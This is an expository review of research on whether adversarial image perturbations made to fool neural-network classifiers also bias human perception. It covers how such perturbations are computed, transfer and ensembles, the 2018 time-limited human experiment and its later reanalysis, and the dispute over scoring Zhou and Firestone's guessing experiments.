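# Human Sensitivity to Adversarial Image Perturbations

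## How adversarial images are made and how human responses to them are measured

An adversarial image is a picture altered or created from scratch to make a neural network mislabel it. Usually, an attacker starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly and adds a small, computed change to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation. The network might then label a school bus an ostrich, while people still see a bus. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in deep networks, called the perturbations "hardly perceptible", and coined the term "adversarial examples".

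For several years researchers assumed that such perturbations don't affect people, though nobody had tested this thoroughly. The question matters to people who study human vision as well as to engineers, because many image networks have layouts based on the primate visual system, and neuroscientists use them as models of it. If a perturbation computed on a network also influences people, the network and people may rely on some of the same visual patterns. Otherwise, the network is a poorer model of human vision than one would expect from its accuracy.

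Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. The definition does not require that the change be invisible to people, or that people and the network disagree. If it did, no image could be adversarial for humans. For photographs, a mistake is a label that differs from the one people gave the original picture, on the assumption that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows.

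### Computing the perturbation

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each class it has learned. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Most networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of those classes are too specific for a human experiment. Few participants know a Chesapeake Bay retriever by name, for example, so experimenters add up the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get a single probability for "dog".

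A targeted attack begins with the choice of a wrong answer, the target class. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the target is "dog". The attacker writes down a loss, −log P(dog | image), which is large while the network gives "dog" a low probability and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. Training a network means lowering a loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. For each of the 196,608 values, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the probability of "dog". In the procedure of Elsayed and colleagues, every value moves 2 units in that direction, the attacker pulls back any value that has strayed too far from the original, and the cycle repeats with a fresh gradient:

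x_new = clip(x_old − 2 · sign(gradient), between x_original − ε and x_original + ε)

Epsilon (ε) is the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 2, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 118 to 122. An untargeted attack follows the same routine but lowers the probability of the correct class and accepts whatever wrong label results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The repeated version is called projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that no other attack relying on gradients alone does much better.

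In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made fooling images without starting from a photograph, so no ε limited the changes. They used artificial evolution, in which a program mutated random noise or geometric patterns, kept whichever version scored highest for some class, and mutated it again. The resulting images look like static or abstract patterns, and an ImageNet network gave many of them a familiar object label with more than 99% confidence. Someone who does not know the label would not guess it, but many of the patterned images contain features of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Unlike a perturbed photograph, a fooling image contains no real object that competes with the target class for a person's answer, so a participant who picks the network's label may simply have noticed one of these features.

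### Why tiny changes add up

A shift of two units in 255 can overturn a confident answer because the effects of many small changes add up. The arithmetic is easiest in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Let each of the 196,608 weights be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let ε = 2. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by 2 and lowers every value with a negative weight by 2. Each change adds 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 to the score, for a total of about 393. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has an expected value of zero and a typical size of 0.002 × √196,608, or about 0.9.

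If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, a shift of about 9 in the score takes it from 99% for one class to 99% for the other. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by more than forty times that amount. Random noise of the same strength at every pixel would typically leave a 99% probability at about 98% or above.

In general, Goodfellow and colleagues explain, the score can grow by ε times the average weight times the number of inputs, so adding pixels allows a larger change in the score without changing any single pixel more. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and raised its error rate to 99% with an ε of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. They remark that even in this simple case, an observer would not readily connect the perturbation with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Szegedy and colleagues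 compared adversarial perturbations with random noise, also on digits. A network still classified about half the digits correctly when random noise made them hard for people to read. Adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that spread made the network misclassify every digit, although people could still read them easily.

Deep networks are not linear, so the example applies to them only in part. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the weakness to deep networks being nearly linear in practice, but a direct test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this. A photograph and its perturbed version do not fall within the same linear stretch of the network's function, and the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. Many small, coordinated changes still add up, but this does not explain why real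 networks have so many directions in which that can happen.

### Transfer, ensembles and robust networks

Because nobody can compute a gradient through a person, every adversarial image in a human experiment relies on transfer, meaning that the perturbation acts on a system that the attacker did not use to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer between networks among their original findings. A fair share of their images also misled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on a separate half of the data.

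Perturbations transfer between networks more easily when they only have to cause an error than when they have to produce a specific wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked five ImageNet networks one at a time on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. After an untargeted attack on one network, the others classified only 5 to 39% of the pictures correctly. Targeted attacks on a single network almost never made the others give the target label. The distortions were large, averaging about 23 units per pixel value, and perturbations below 2 units transferred poorly.

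The remedy was to attack an ensemble, a set of networks that a single perturbation must fool at once. Liu and colleagues used ensembles to make a large proportion of targeted images transfer with the intended label. For their human experiment, Elsayed and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of ten networks and followed the gradient of that average. They also placed a layer in front of each network to blur the image towards its edges, as the eye does.

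Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are roughly orthogonal, so much of any single perturbation is specific to the network it came from. Averaging across networks cancels that part, which plausibly explains why ensembles help. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an example in which averaging many networks' perturbations for the same photograph produced a visible frog. In experiments on people, an ensemble gives the perturbation its best chance of having an effect, but it may do so by adding a faint picture of the target class, which would make a human response much less surprising.

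Networks can also learn to withstand perturbations. In adversarial training, an attack perturbs each training image as harmfully as it can within ε, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two nested parts,

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum the training. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit network's errors on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The product is a robust network, and the word has a narrow sense: small perturbations of the kind used in training change the network's answer less often. The protection is still partial, for according to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness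 does not entail human-aligned categorization*, four leading robust ImageNet networks classify 71.0 to 79.7% of clean photographs correctly and only 42.2 to 62.3% once AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, has perturbed them at ε = 4.

### Features that predict the class but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns in the data that do predict an image's class. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not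 robust, because a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so a network can come to rely on a faint texture as readily as on ears and tails if both predict the class equally well.

In their main experiment, they slightly perturbed each training photograph until a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labeled it as that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat". To a human, the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher variant, each class was assigned its own fixed wrong class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the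 wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have carried information that holds for real photographs. That would also explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features.

Researchers disagree about how far the account applies. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial images can arise in other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that don't use non-robust features and only exploit a flaw in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as the features of natural images, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

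*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) may offer the most consequential proposal for human vision. It divides non-robust features into two groups. Some are accidents of the dataset with no tie to anything meaningful, and people would have no use for them. Others look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with the patterns that make up robust features, and people might well be somewhat sensitive to these. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans, but they did not test this with participants.

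### Measuring what a perturbation does to a person

People asked what a slightly perturbed cat photograph shows will say a cat, an answer too coarse to reveal a weak influence. Experimenters therefore use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. With two options, someone unaffected by the perturbation will choose the target class half the time, provided nothing else favours either option. The perceptual bias is the amount by which the observed share exceeds this chance level, so a share of 52% is a bias of two percentage points. Many responses are needed to detect a small bias. If responses are independent, it takes about 2,500 of them for a share of 52% to lie two standard errors above chance.

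A second technique is to show the picture very briefly. In the first human experiment, the photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each, to curtail further processing of the picture. People make errors at this speed even on clean photographs, so a small additional influence can show up in the error rate. The short exposure also limits the time for signals from later visual areas to travel back to earlier ones, which should make the brain behave more like the one-way networks used to create the perturbation. However, the result is then established only for brief viewing. Later experiments removed the time limit and had participants compare two perturbed versions of the same photograph, so that the visible object did not favour either choice.

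Any strong enough pattern will spoil a photograph to some degree, so experimenters need a control of equal strength. In the flipped control, they mirror the perturbation before adding it to the same photograph, which preserves its size and texture but means it no longer fits the edges and surfaces of the picture. On two networks outside the ensemble of Elsayed and colleagues, the unflipped perturbations produced the target label 57 to 89% of the time, and the flipped ones at most about 1.5%.

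A perturbation and its flipped control have identical statistics, but they may not be equally visible once added to a picture, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They found that the unflipped versions did look more distorted. An unflipped perturbation can also cover the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog, such as the whiskers. Higher error rates than under the flipped control therefore show that noise strength alone doesn't explain the errors, but they don't rule out the possibility that the perturbation hid those features.

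Three questions need separate answers: whether the person notices the perturbation, whether it lowers accuracy, and whether it pushes choices towards the target class. Noticing a perturbation is weak evidence that it affects a person's choices, since people can see a speckle on a photograph and ignore it. A drop in accuracy is more informative but ambiguous. When the only options are "cat" and "dog" and a cat picture has been pushed towards "dog", every error counts as a choice of the target, even though a smudge on the lens could cause the same errors.

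To test whether a perturbation steers people towards a particular answer, rather than only lowering image quality, Elsayed and colleagues also used trials with no correct option. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. Lower image quality alone would not favour either answer, so a consistent excess of "dog" responses must come from something specific in the perturbation.

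### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that people have a weaker form of the same sensitivity. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a perturbed photograph as containing a predominant signal, the visible object, and a subordinate one, the perturbation. On this view, people and networks respond to both signals, but people rely mostly on the object and networks mostly on the perturbation. The human bias should then point in the same direction as the network's error, grow with ε, and appear most clearly when the answer can't be determined from the visible object. The bias may be very small. In one of their experiments, at ε = 2, people chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to compute the perturbation did so on 85.3%.

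The rival hypothesis is that human and network vision differ in kind, because networks use patterns that play no part in human object recognition. On this view, when people choose the same label as the network, they are responding to a recognisable fragment of the target class, damage to the picture, or a set of answer options that leaves one obvious guess. Without these cues, human choices should fall to chance. The hypothesis still allows for people to have adversarial images of their own, which no existing network would help anyone to find.

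If perturbations reliably pushed people's responses towards the target class, that would be evidence against a complete difference in kind between human and network vision, but it would not show how much the two share. Reznik and colleagues stress that perturbations can transfer when the two correspond only partly. The same perturbation may push both a person and a network towards "dog" even if they draw the line between dogs and cats in quite different places.

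## The first test on people: images flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google Brain, tested whether perturbations computed on networks also affect people. They thought either answer would be useful. If people proved immune, engineers would know that immunity is possible and could look for the brain's mechanism. If people could be fooled too, it might make more sense to accept that image networks are fallible and to design the systems around them to stay secure despite their errors.

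### Perturbations made for human eyes

The team chose most settings to give the perturbations a good chance of working. They merged ImageNet's narrow classes into six that every participant would know, and paired them: cats with dogs ("pets"), spiders with snakes ("hazard") and broccoli with cabbage ("vegetables"). They then attacked ten convolutional networks at once. These networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture, came in six designs from the Inception and ResNet families. A perturbed photograph entered the main comparison only if all ten networks classified it as the other member of its pair.

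The blurring layer in front of each network approximated the limits of human eyesight. Unlike a camera, a person looking at the centre of a screen sees fine detail only in roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field, and resolution falls off steadily beyond that. The pictures were about 15 cm wide and participants sat 61 cm away, so each picture spanned 14.2 degrees and most of it lay outside the sharp region. Without the layer, an attack that relied on fine detail near the border might fool every network and still be invisible to a person. The layer used the viewing distance, the picture size and measurements of the macaque visual system to estimate how much detail an eye could pick up at each point, and removed the rest. Because the gradient passed through the layer, the attack had to use detail that a person could see.

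The blur layer may not have mattered much. Veerabadran and colleagues, a group that includes all seven 2018 authors, later found no reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it and called it "not essential".

Perturbation strength probably mattered more. For the main comparison the team set ε = 32, an eighth of the full pixel range, and participants could see the perturbation. The team wanted the strongest perturbation at which a person with unlimited time would still give the original label. To make room for these changes, they compressed the photographs' pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, since a pixel at 250 could not otherwise have risen by 32.

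### What happened in a trial

The researchers recruited 38 people from their institute who were not involved in the team's projects. Each session covered one pair of classes. Thirty-five people did sessions with pets, 24 with hazards and 32 with vegetables, and each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen, which the participant had to look at for half a second to a second. The picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by the ten masks. The participant pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog", and could respond until a little over two seconds after the last mask. The team checked the timing with a light sensor and found that exposures stayed within 4 milliseconds of the intended length.

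Elsayed and colleagues assigned the classes to the buttons at random for each session, so one of their anonymous reviewers asked whether some errors were slips of the finger. Labels next to the buttons and a few practice trials reduced that risk. The program also mixed clean and perturbed pictures within each session, so slips would be about as common for both and would add noise to the results without producing a difference between conditions.

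### Four kinds of picture

Clean photographs gave the baseline error rate for such a short flash. The team removed photographs in which colour or brightness gave the answer away. For instance, most pictures with a large green lawn showed a dog, so a participant could have scored well by answering "dog" to anything green.

In the adversarial condition, people saw a photograph perturbed towards the other class in its pair, so that the networks classified a cat, for example, as a dog. If people made more errors on these images than on the clean photographs, that would show that the perturbation affects them, but any visible noise might also increase errors.

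The flipped control accounts for the effect of adding noise. The team turned each perturbation upside down, which is a fairly lenient control because the top and bottom of a photograph often differ a lot. For this reason, Veerabadran and colleagues flipped perturbations from left to right in a later experiment.

In the fourth condition, which the team called "false", neither option was correct, as with the aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". This condition tested whether the perturbation pushed people towards a particular answer. The perturbations were slightly stronger, at ε = 40. Half the pictures had one target and half the other, so someone who always answered "dog" when unsure would match the target only half the time.

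### Choices moved towards the target

In the false condition, participants chose the target class significantly more often than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbations had biased people towards the class the networks assigned.

Another reviewer doubted this and asked whether the team had picked source and target classes that people would confuse anyway, since dogs and cats look alike in a brief flash. The controls rule this out as an explanation for the difference in error rates, because people would confuse cats with dogs in clean and flipped pictures as well. In the false condition, the even split between targets mostly cancels the effect of any such resemblance. If an unperturbed picture happens to look a little like a dog,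 that raises agreement when the target is "dog" and lowers it equally when the target is "cat".

The split might be slightly biased, because the team kept a false picture only if it fooled at least seven of the ten networks. If a fox photograph passed this filter when pushed toward "dog" but not when pushed toward "cat", the dog-targeted pictures would include more foxes, which people would call dogs with or without a perturbation. The paper's illustrations show the same photograph in both versions, and if the whole set was built that way, this bias would not arise. The experiment did not include a flipped version of the false pictures, which would have shown whether the bias affected the results.

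### Accuracy fell below both controls

When the correct answer was one of the choices, people made more errors on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The difference from the flipped control was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for hazards (p = 0.05). The table gives the number of participants whose accuracy followed this pattern. Its last two columns show how often the same kind of picture produced the target label in two networks that the team did not use to create the attack.

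| Group | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on flipped control | Attack success, ResNet V2 50 | Attack success, Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87% | 89% |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85% | 87% |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57% | 74% |

The comparison with clean pictures is more impressive but less informative, because it includes whatever harm ordinary noise does. Against the flipped control, the pattern across individuals is modest. A fair coin tossed 35 times comes up heads at least 22 times about 9% of the time, so the count for pets is weak evidence by itself. The lower p-values come from pooling all the trials, which gives the test far more data but combines many answers from the same people.

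Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated the size of the drop, which the 2018 paper does not give as a single number. Averaged over the three groups, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial pictures than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The calculation uses each person's score in each group. Many people took part in more than one group, so the 91 scores come from only 38 people and are not fully independent, and the interval may be somewhat too narrow.

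The effect on people, four to nine points, was small compared with the effect on the networks. The two left-out networks classified 85 to 95% of the flipped pictures correctly, but only 6 to 17% of the adversarial ones. The Inception V3 model, which had been adversarially trained, was fooled slightly more often than the other. Both networks were hardest to fool on vegetables, the group where people also showed the weakest bias in the false condition. With only three groups, this match could easily be a coincidence.

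An average can also hide pictures that worked very well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) presented the study in a September talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, and the slides give people's answers for two examples. Two of seven participants called a clean photograph of a dog a cat, compared with all seven who saw the adversarial version and one of six who saw the flipped version. In the other example, one of four people mistook a clean picture of a spider for a snake, compared with four of six who saw the adversarial version. These results are striking, but the team picked the examples as illustrations, and each is based on only a handful of answers.

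### Response times

In the false condition, people answered fastest for hazards, then pets, then vegetables. The bias was strongest for hazards and weakest for vegetables, and the team reported a correlation of −1 between bias and response time (p < 0.01). They suggested that people felt surer of their choice when the perturbation worked better on them.

That correlation rests on three points, the average of each group. Two unrelated measures would rank three groups in exactly opposite orders one time in six. The small p-value shows only that the points also lay very nearly on a straight line. The groups also had different answer options, and people may simply answer faster when choosing between "spider" and "snake" than between "broccoli" and "cabbage". The team also reports the relation within groups, which would be better evidence because the answer options stay the same. However, the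 plot in the slides of Elsayed and colleagues gives p-values of 0.05, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31 for some of its comparisons, so the support within groups looks uneven.

When the right answer was available, people instead took longer on average over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons reached significance. The team attributes the delay to competition between the real cat and the added evidence for a dog. That is plausible, but people would also slow down if the picture's useful details were hard to make out.

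### Did the perturbation change the object or hide it?

With a large enough ε, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a person who answered "dog" would be right. Elsayed and colleagues argue that their perturbations did not do this, because people with no time limit generally still see the original class, and they invite readers to check the printed examples. They also sent pictures to 13 people who could look for as long as they liked, and none mistook the adversarial spider for a snake. The slides make the stronger claim that transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing.

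Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task in a larger test, with 50 online participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for flipped ones, a statistically significant difference. People still got more than 86% of the adversarial pictures right, which is good evidence that the attack had not turned most of the cats into dogs, though it may have done so in a few pictures.

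But a gap of 4.6 points remained, within the range of 4 to 9 points found with brief flashes. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the brief-flash results came from a laboratory and covered three pairs of classes, while the 4.6-point gap was measured on people's own screens with one pair. Still, it suggests that the adversarial pictures cause extra errors even when people have time to look.

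Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that some of the effect in the original experiment may have come from perturbations hiding the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. The flipped control does not rule this out. The attack would tend to hide those features, since weakening the evidence for "cat" also makes the networks more likely to classify the image as "dog". Hiding them would cause extra errors with or without a time limit.

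The attack's visible changes partly fit the explanation. The 2018 team noticed that perturbations often broke up the edges of objects, which would hide features. Other perturbations strengthened edges, created new boundaries between textures, altered a surface's texture, or used dark areas, where a small change in pixel value is easier to see. Several of these changes could add evidence for the target class. The team describes these observations as informal and did not test which kinds of change affected people.

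However, hidden features cannot explain the bias in the false condition, where there was no correct answer to hide. This bias is the study's best evidence that the perturbations contain something people associate with the target class. But that something may be a faint but recognisable snout or ear, which an attack on an ensemble can produce. In that case, choosing "dog" would be a sensible response to the image.

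An example in the paper's supplement suggests that the steps taken to make perturbations transfer also made them easier for people to interpret. It shows a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, perturbed using ensembles of different sizes. The cat looks more like a dog as the number of networks rises from one to ten. The team did not use this picture in the experiment and says that typical pictures did not fool people who had time to look. If the suggestion is right, the finding is that people and networks agree about some visible fragments of a dog, which is a weaker claim than that people respond to patterns they cannot make sense of.

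### The time limit and the title

An early preprint of the study by Elsayed and colleagues was titled *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. The conference version changed "human" vision to "time-limited humans", which fits the experiment better because nearly all of its human data come from images flashed once for 63 or 71 milliseconds. One reviewer thought this restriction limited the contribution and made some of the findings questionable, since people normally look at the world without a time limit. Another suggested measuring performance at longer and shorter exposures, which would have shown how quickly the effect fades.

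Because the team never varied the exposure within the main task, the experiment cannot show whether the flash mattered because it made people less accurate overall or because it left little time for feedback within the brain. The slides nevertheless conclude that the decision boundary of human vision, the line between classes, seems consistent with that of an ensemble of convolutional networks. That conclusion goes well beyond what a drop of a few percentage points can support, and the slides also note that people remained far more robust than the networks even under time pressure.

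### One experiment in two papers

Experiment 1 in Veerabadran and colleagues' 2023 paper is the 2018 experiment with a new statistical analysis, according to the paper's data statement. Both papers describe 38 participants, with 35, 24 and 32 of them tested on the same three pairs of classes, and the same ε of 32, screen, button box and exposure times. Counting the papers as separate confirmations would therefore count the same 38 people twice. The 2023 paper reports the error rates but leaves out the false condition.

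No independent laboratory appears to have repeated the 63-millisecond test. The test without a time limit used new participants, but the same group of researchers ran it to check an objection. In the later experiments in the 2023 paper, people compared two pictures at their own pace, so those experiments add evidence on the wider question but don't repeat the flash experiment.

The closest outside result differs from this one, but it was obtained under different conditions. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that people's answers stayed "highly stable" when small perturbations came from standard networks. Because those perturbations were small, the finding does not contradict an effect at ε = 32, but it does mean that the 2018 result cannot be assumed to hold for the barely visible perturbations that made adversarial images famous.

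## Guessing the label a network gave: eight experiments and a dispute over scoring

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations for human viewers and showed the pictures for a fraction of a second. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019), two psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, instead used adversarial images that other researchers had made only to fool a network. They left each image on the screen until the participant answered.

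They wanted to test a remark by Nguyen and colleagues, who had called fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without showing the images to participants.

The experimenters told participants about a machine that identifies pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess which answer it had given. This is easier than being fooled, since a person can guess that the machine's answer was "bagel" without seeing a bagel.

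The study had eight experiments, numbered 1 to 7 with the third split in two, and 1,800 online participants. Each experiment had its own group of 200, except the last, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone left out people who quit early or whose median response time was under a second, and report that the results held with or without these exclusions.

### Five sets of images

The first four experiments used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns. AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet network, gave each a familiar label such as "pinwheel" or "bagel". In Experiment 1, participants chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47 images, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

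People might choose AlexNet's label over a random one just by matching colours. For a golden blob, a person may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" because bagels are golden. Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". People still leaned towards AlexNet's first choice, but less strongly, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people could pick up on more than superficial resemblance. That conclusion depends on the second choice being hard to reject. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, doubt that it was, because AlexNet usually put more than 99% of its confidence in its first choice. They tested harder options in their own experiments.

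Experiment 3a showed all 48 labels at once, which is closer to the network's task of choosing among 1,000. Experiment 3b kept the 48 labels but dropped the story about the machine. Participants saw the question "What is this?" and were told to pick a label if they had to. The results were almost the same, which suggests that under both instructions people chose whichever label the picture most resembled.

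Experiment 4 used eight images that look like coloured television static, though on close inspection many have a small blob near the middle. Participants saw a label such as "robin", five photographs of robins, and all eight images, and chose which of the eight matched best.

The last three experiments used images that do show something recognisable:

- In Experiment 5, an attack had altered up to 14% of the pixels in 100 handwritten digits, so that a digit-reading network misread them. Participants chose which of the other nine digits the machine had seen.
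- Experiment 6 used 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner. The attack, called LaVAN, can change as few as 2% of the pixels and leave the main object untouched, and still make a network call a daisy a jaguar.
- Experiment 7 used 106 computer-rendered 3D objects with altered surface textures, such as an orange that a network takes for a power drill from several angles. Participants saw three views of each object.

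In Experiments 6 and 7 the choice was again between the network's label and a random one, with example photographs of both.

### Two scores from the same answers

Zhou and Firestone's main score in every experiment was the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. They also reported the percentage of images on which participants agreed with the network more often than chance. They reported mean agreement, the percentage of images on which the average participant chose the network's label, only for Experiment 1. Dujmović and colleagues at the University of Bristol used Zhou and Firestone's public data to calculate it for every experiment.

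The table shows both scores, each with the value that pure guessing would produce. The 45% guessing value for Experiments 3a and 3b comes from Dujmović and colleagues, and the others for the head count follow from the same calculation.

| Experiment | Images | Options | Head count | Head count from guessing | Mean agreement | Mean agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolved patterns | 2 labels | 98% | 50% | 74.2% | 50% |
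| 2 | Evolved patterns | Network's top 2 labels | 91% | 50% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 45% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 45% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Television static | 8 images | 81% | 46% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 43% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Photographs with a corner patch | 2 labels | 87% | 50% | 73.5% | 50% |
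| 7 | 3D objects | 2 labels | 83% | 50% | 59.6% | 50% |

The share of participants who scored above chance barely changes from one experiment to the next, while mean agreement with the network ranges from 10% to 74%. The number of answer options explains only part of that range. On the altered digits, 89% of participants scored above chance, but the average participant beat guessing by only five percentage points.

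### The blindfolded participant

In Experiment 3a the head count is 88% and the mean agreement 10.1%. To explain the gap, Dujmović and colleagues imagine a blindfolded participant who picks one of the 48 labels at random for each of the 48 images. Each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching the network, so the participant can expect one match in total. The probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48 − k),

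where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. The formula gives a 36.4% chance of no matches, 37.2% of exactly one and 26.4% of two or more.

The head count includes everyone with two or more matches. People with exactly one match are at chance, so Zhou and Firestone counted half of them. If everyone guessed at random, 26.4% would get two or more matches and 37.2% would get exactly one, so the head count would be 45%.

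The real participants reached 88%, so they were not guessing blindly. But someone who matched the network on only two of the 48 images counted as much as someone who matched it on all 48. If every participant had a 10.1% chance of matching on each image, almost all of them would get at least two matches, and the head count would be about 98%. We should therefore expect a head count near 90% if most people agree weakly with the network.

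The image count has the same property. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) pointed out in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* that about four people in 200 would choose the network's label for a given image by chance. If five did so, the image counted towards the 79% of images that Zhou and Firestone reported for Experiment 3a.

### What each score is good for

Firestone reviewed the Bristol paper for the journal *eLife*, which published his comments with the reply by Dujmović and colleagues. He defended the head count with an analogy. If 95% of the people who try a diet lose weight, the claim that it is totally ineffective is false, even if most of them lost only a pound. An average could hide how many people lost weight, because a few large losses might offset small gains by the majority.

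The head count suits Zhou and Firestone's original question, whether fooling images mean nothing at all to people. Firestone also noted that 88% is more impressive when the guessing level is 45% than if it were 50%, as a reader might assume. Mean agreement better measures how far people and networks agree, which matters more for whether they see alike. The Bristol group accepted that the two scores suit different questions and withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound", used in an earlier draft.

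They still objected to how Zhou and Firestone had described the results. In Experiment 1, 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, which the 2019 paper calls a sign of "surprisingly universal agreement". But that figure doesn't show how often each person agreed with the network. Participants disagreed with it on about a quarter of the images, even with only two labels to choose from. In Experiments 3a and 3b, none of the 335 participants matched the network on as many as half the images.

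Firestone replied that the task with 48 labels was meant to be demanding. People often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all the labels, and he considered 10% impressive in those conditions, against a chance level of 2%. That is a fair point, but it also means the low figure partly reflects how carefully people searched the list.

A third way to score the data is to count the participants who agreed with the network more often than luck would explain. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* reanalyzed the public data this way. In Experiment 3a, 47.4% of participants reached the required four matches, compared with about 2% expected from random guessing. An early version of the Bristol paper gave 57.8%, probably because it excluded people who had clicked through too fast. On either figure, roughly half the participants individually showed clear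 evidence of agreeing with the network.

The same post reports much lower shares for some later experiments (8.4% for the static images, 15.1% for the digits and 16.3% for the 3D objects). These figures make the results look worse than they are, because the post's code sets a stricter threshold for Experiments 4 to 7 than for the earlier ones. With only eight static images, a participant had to match the network on five of them to be counted.

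### A few clear images and many vague ones

Agreement also varied widely among the 48 images, which the averages don't show. In the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues, agreement on 21 of the 48 evolved patterns was "at or below chance" when people had all 48 labels to choose from. Firestone pointed out that only nine of these were below chance. The other 12 were slightly above it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the easier Experiment 1, agreement was significantly above chance for 41 of the 48 images.

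A few images account for much of the agreement. One that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and Dujmović and colleagues doubt that anyone would call it uninterpretable. When people and a network agree about such an image, the network has classified it correctly, so the image is hardly adversarial.

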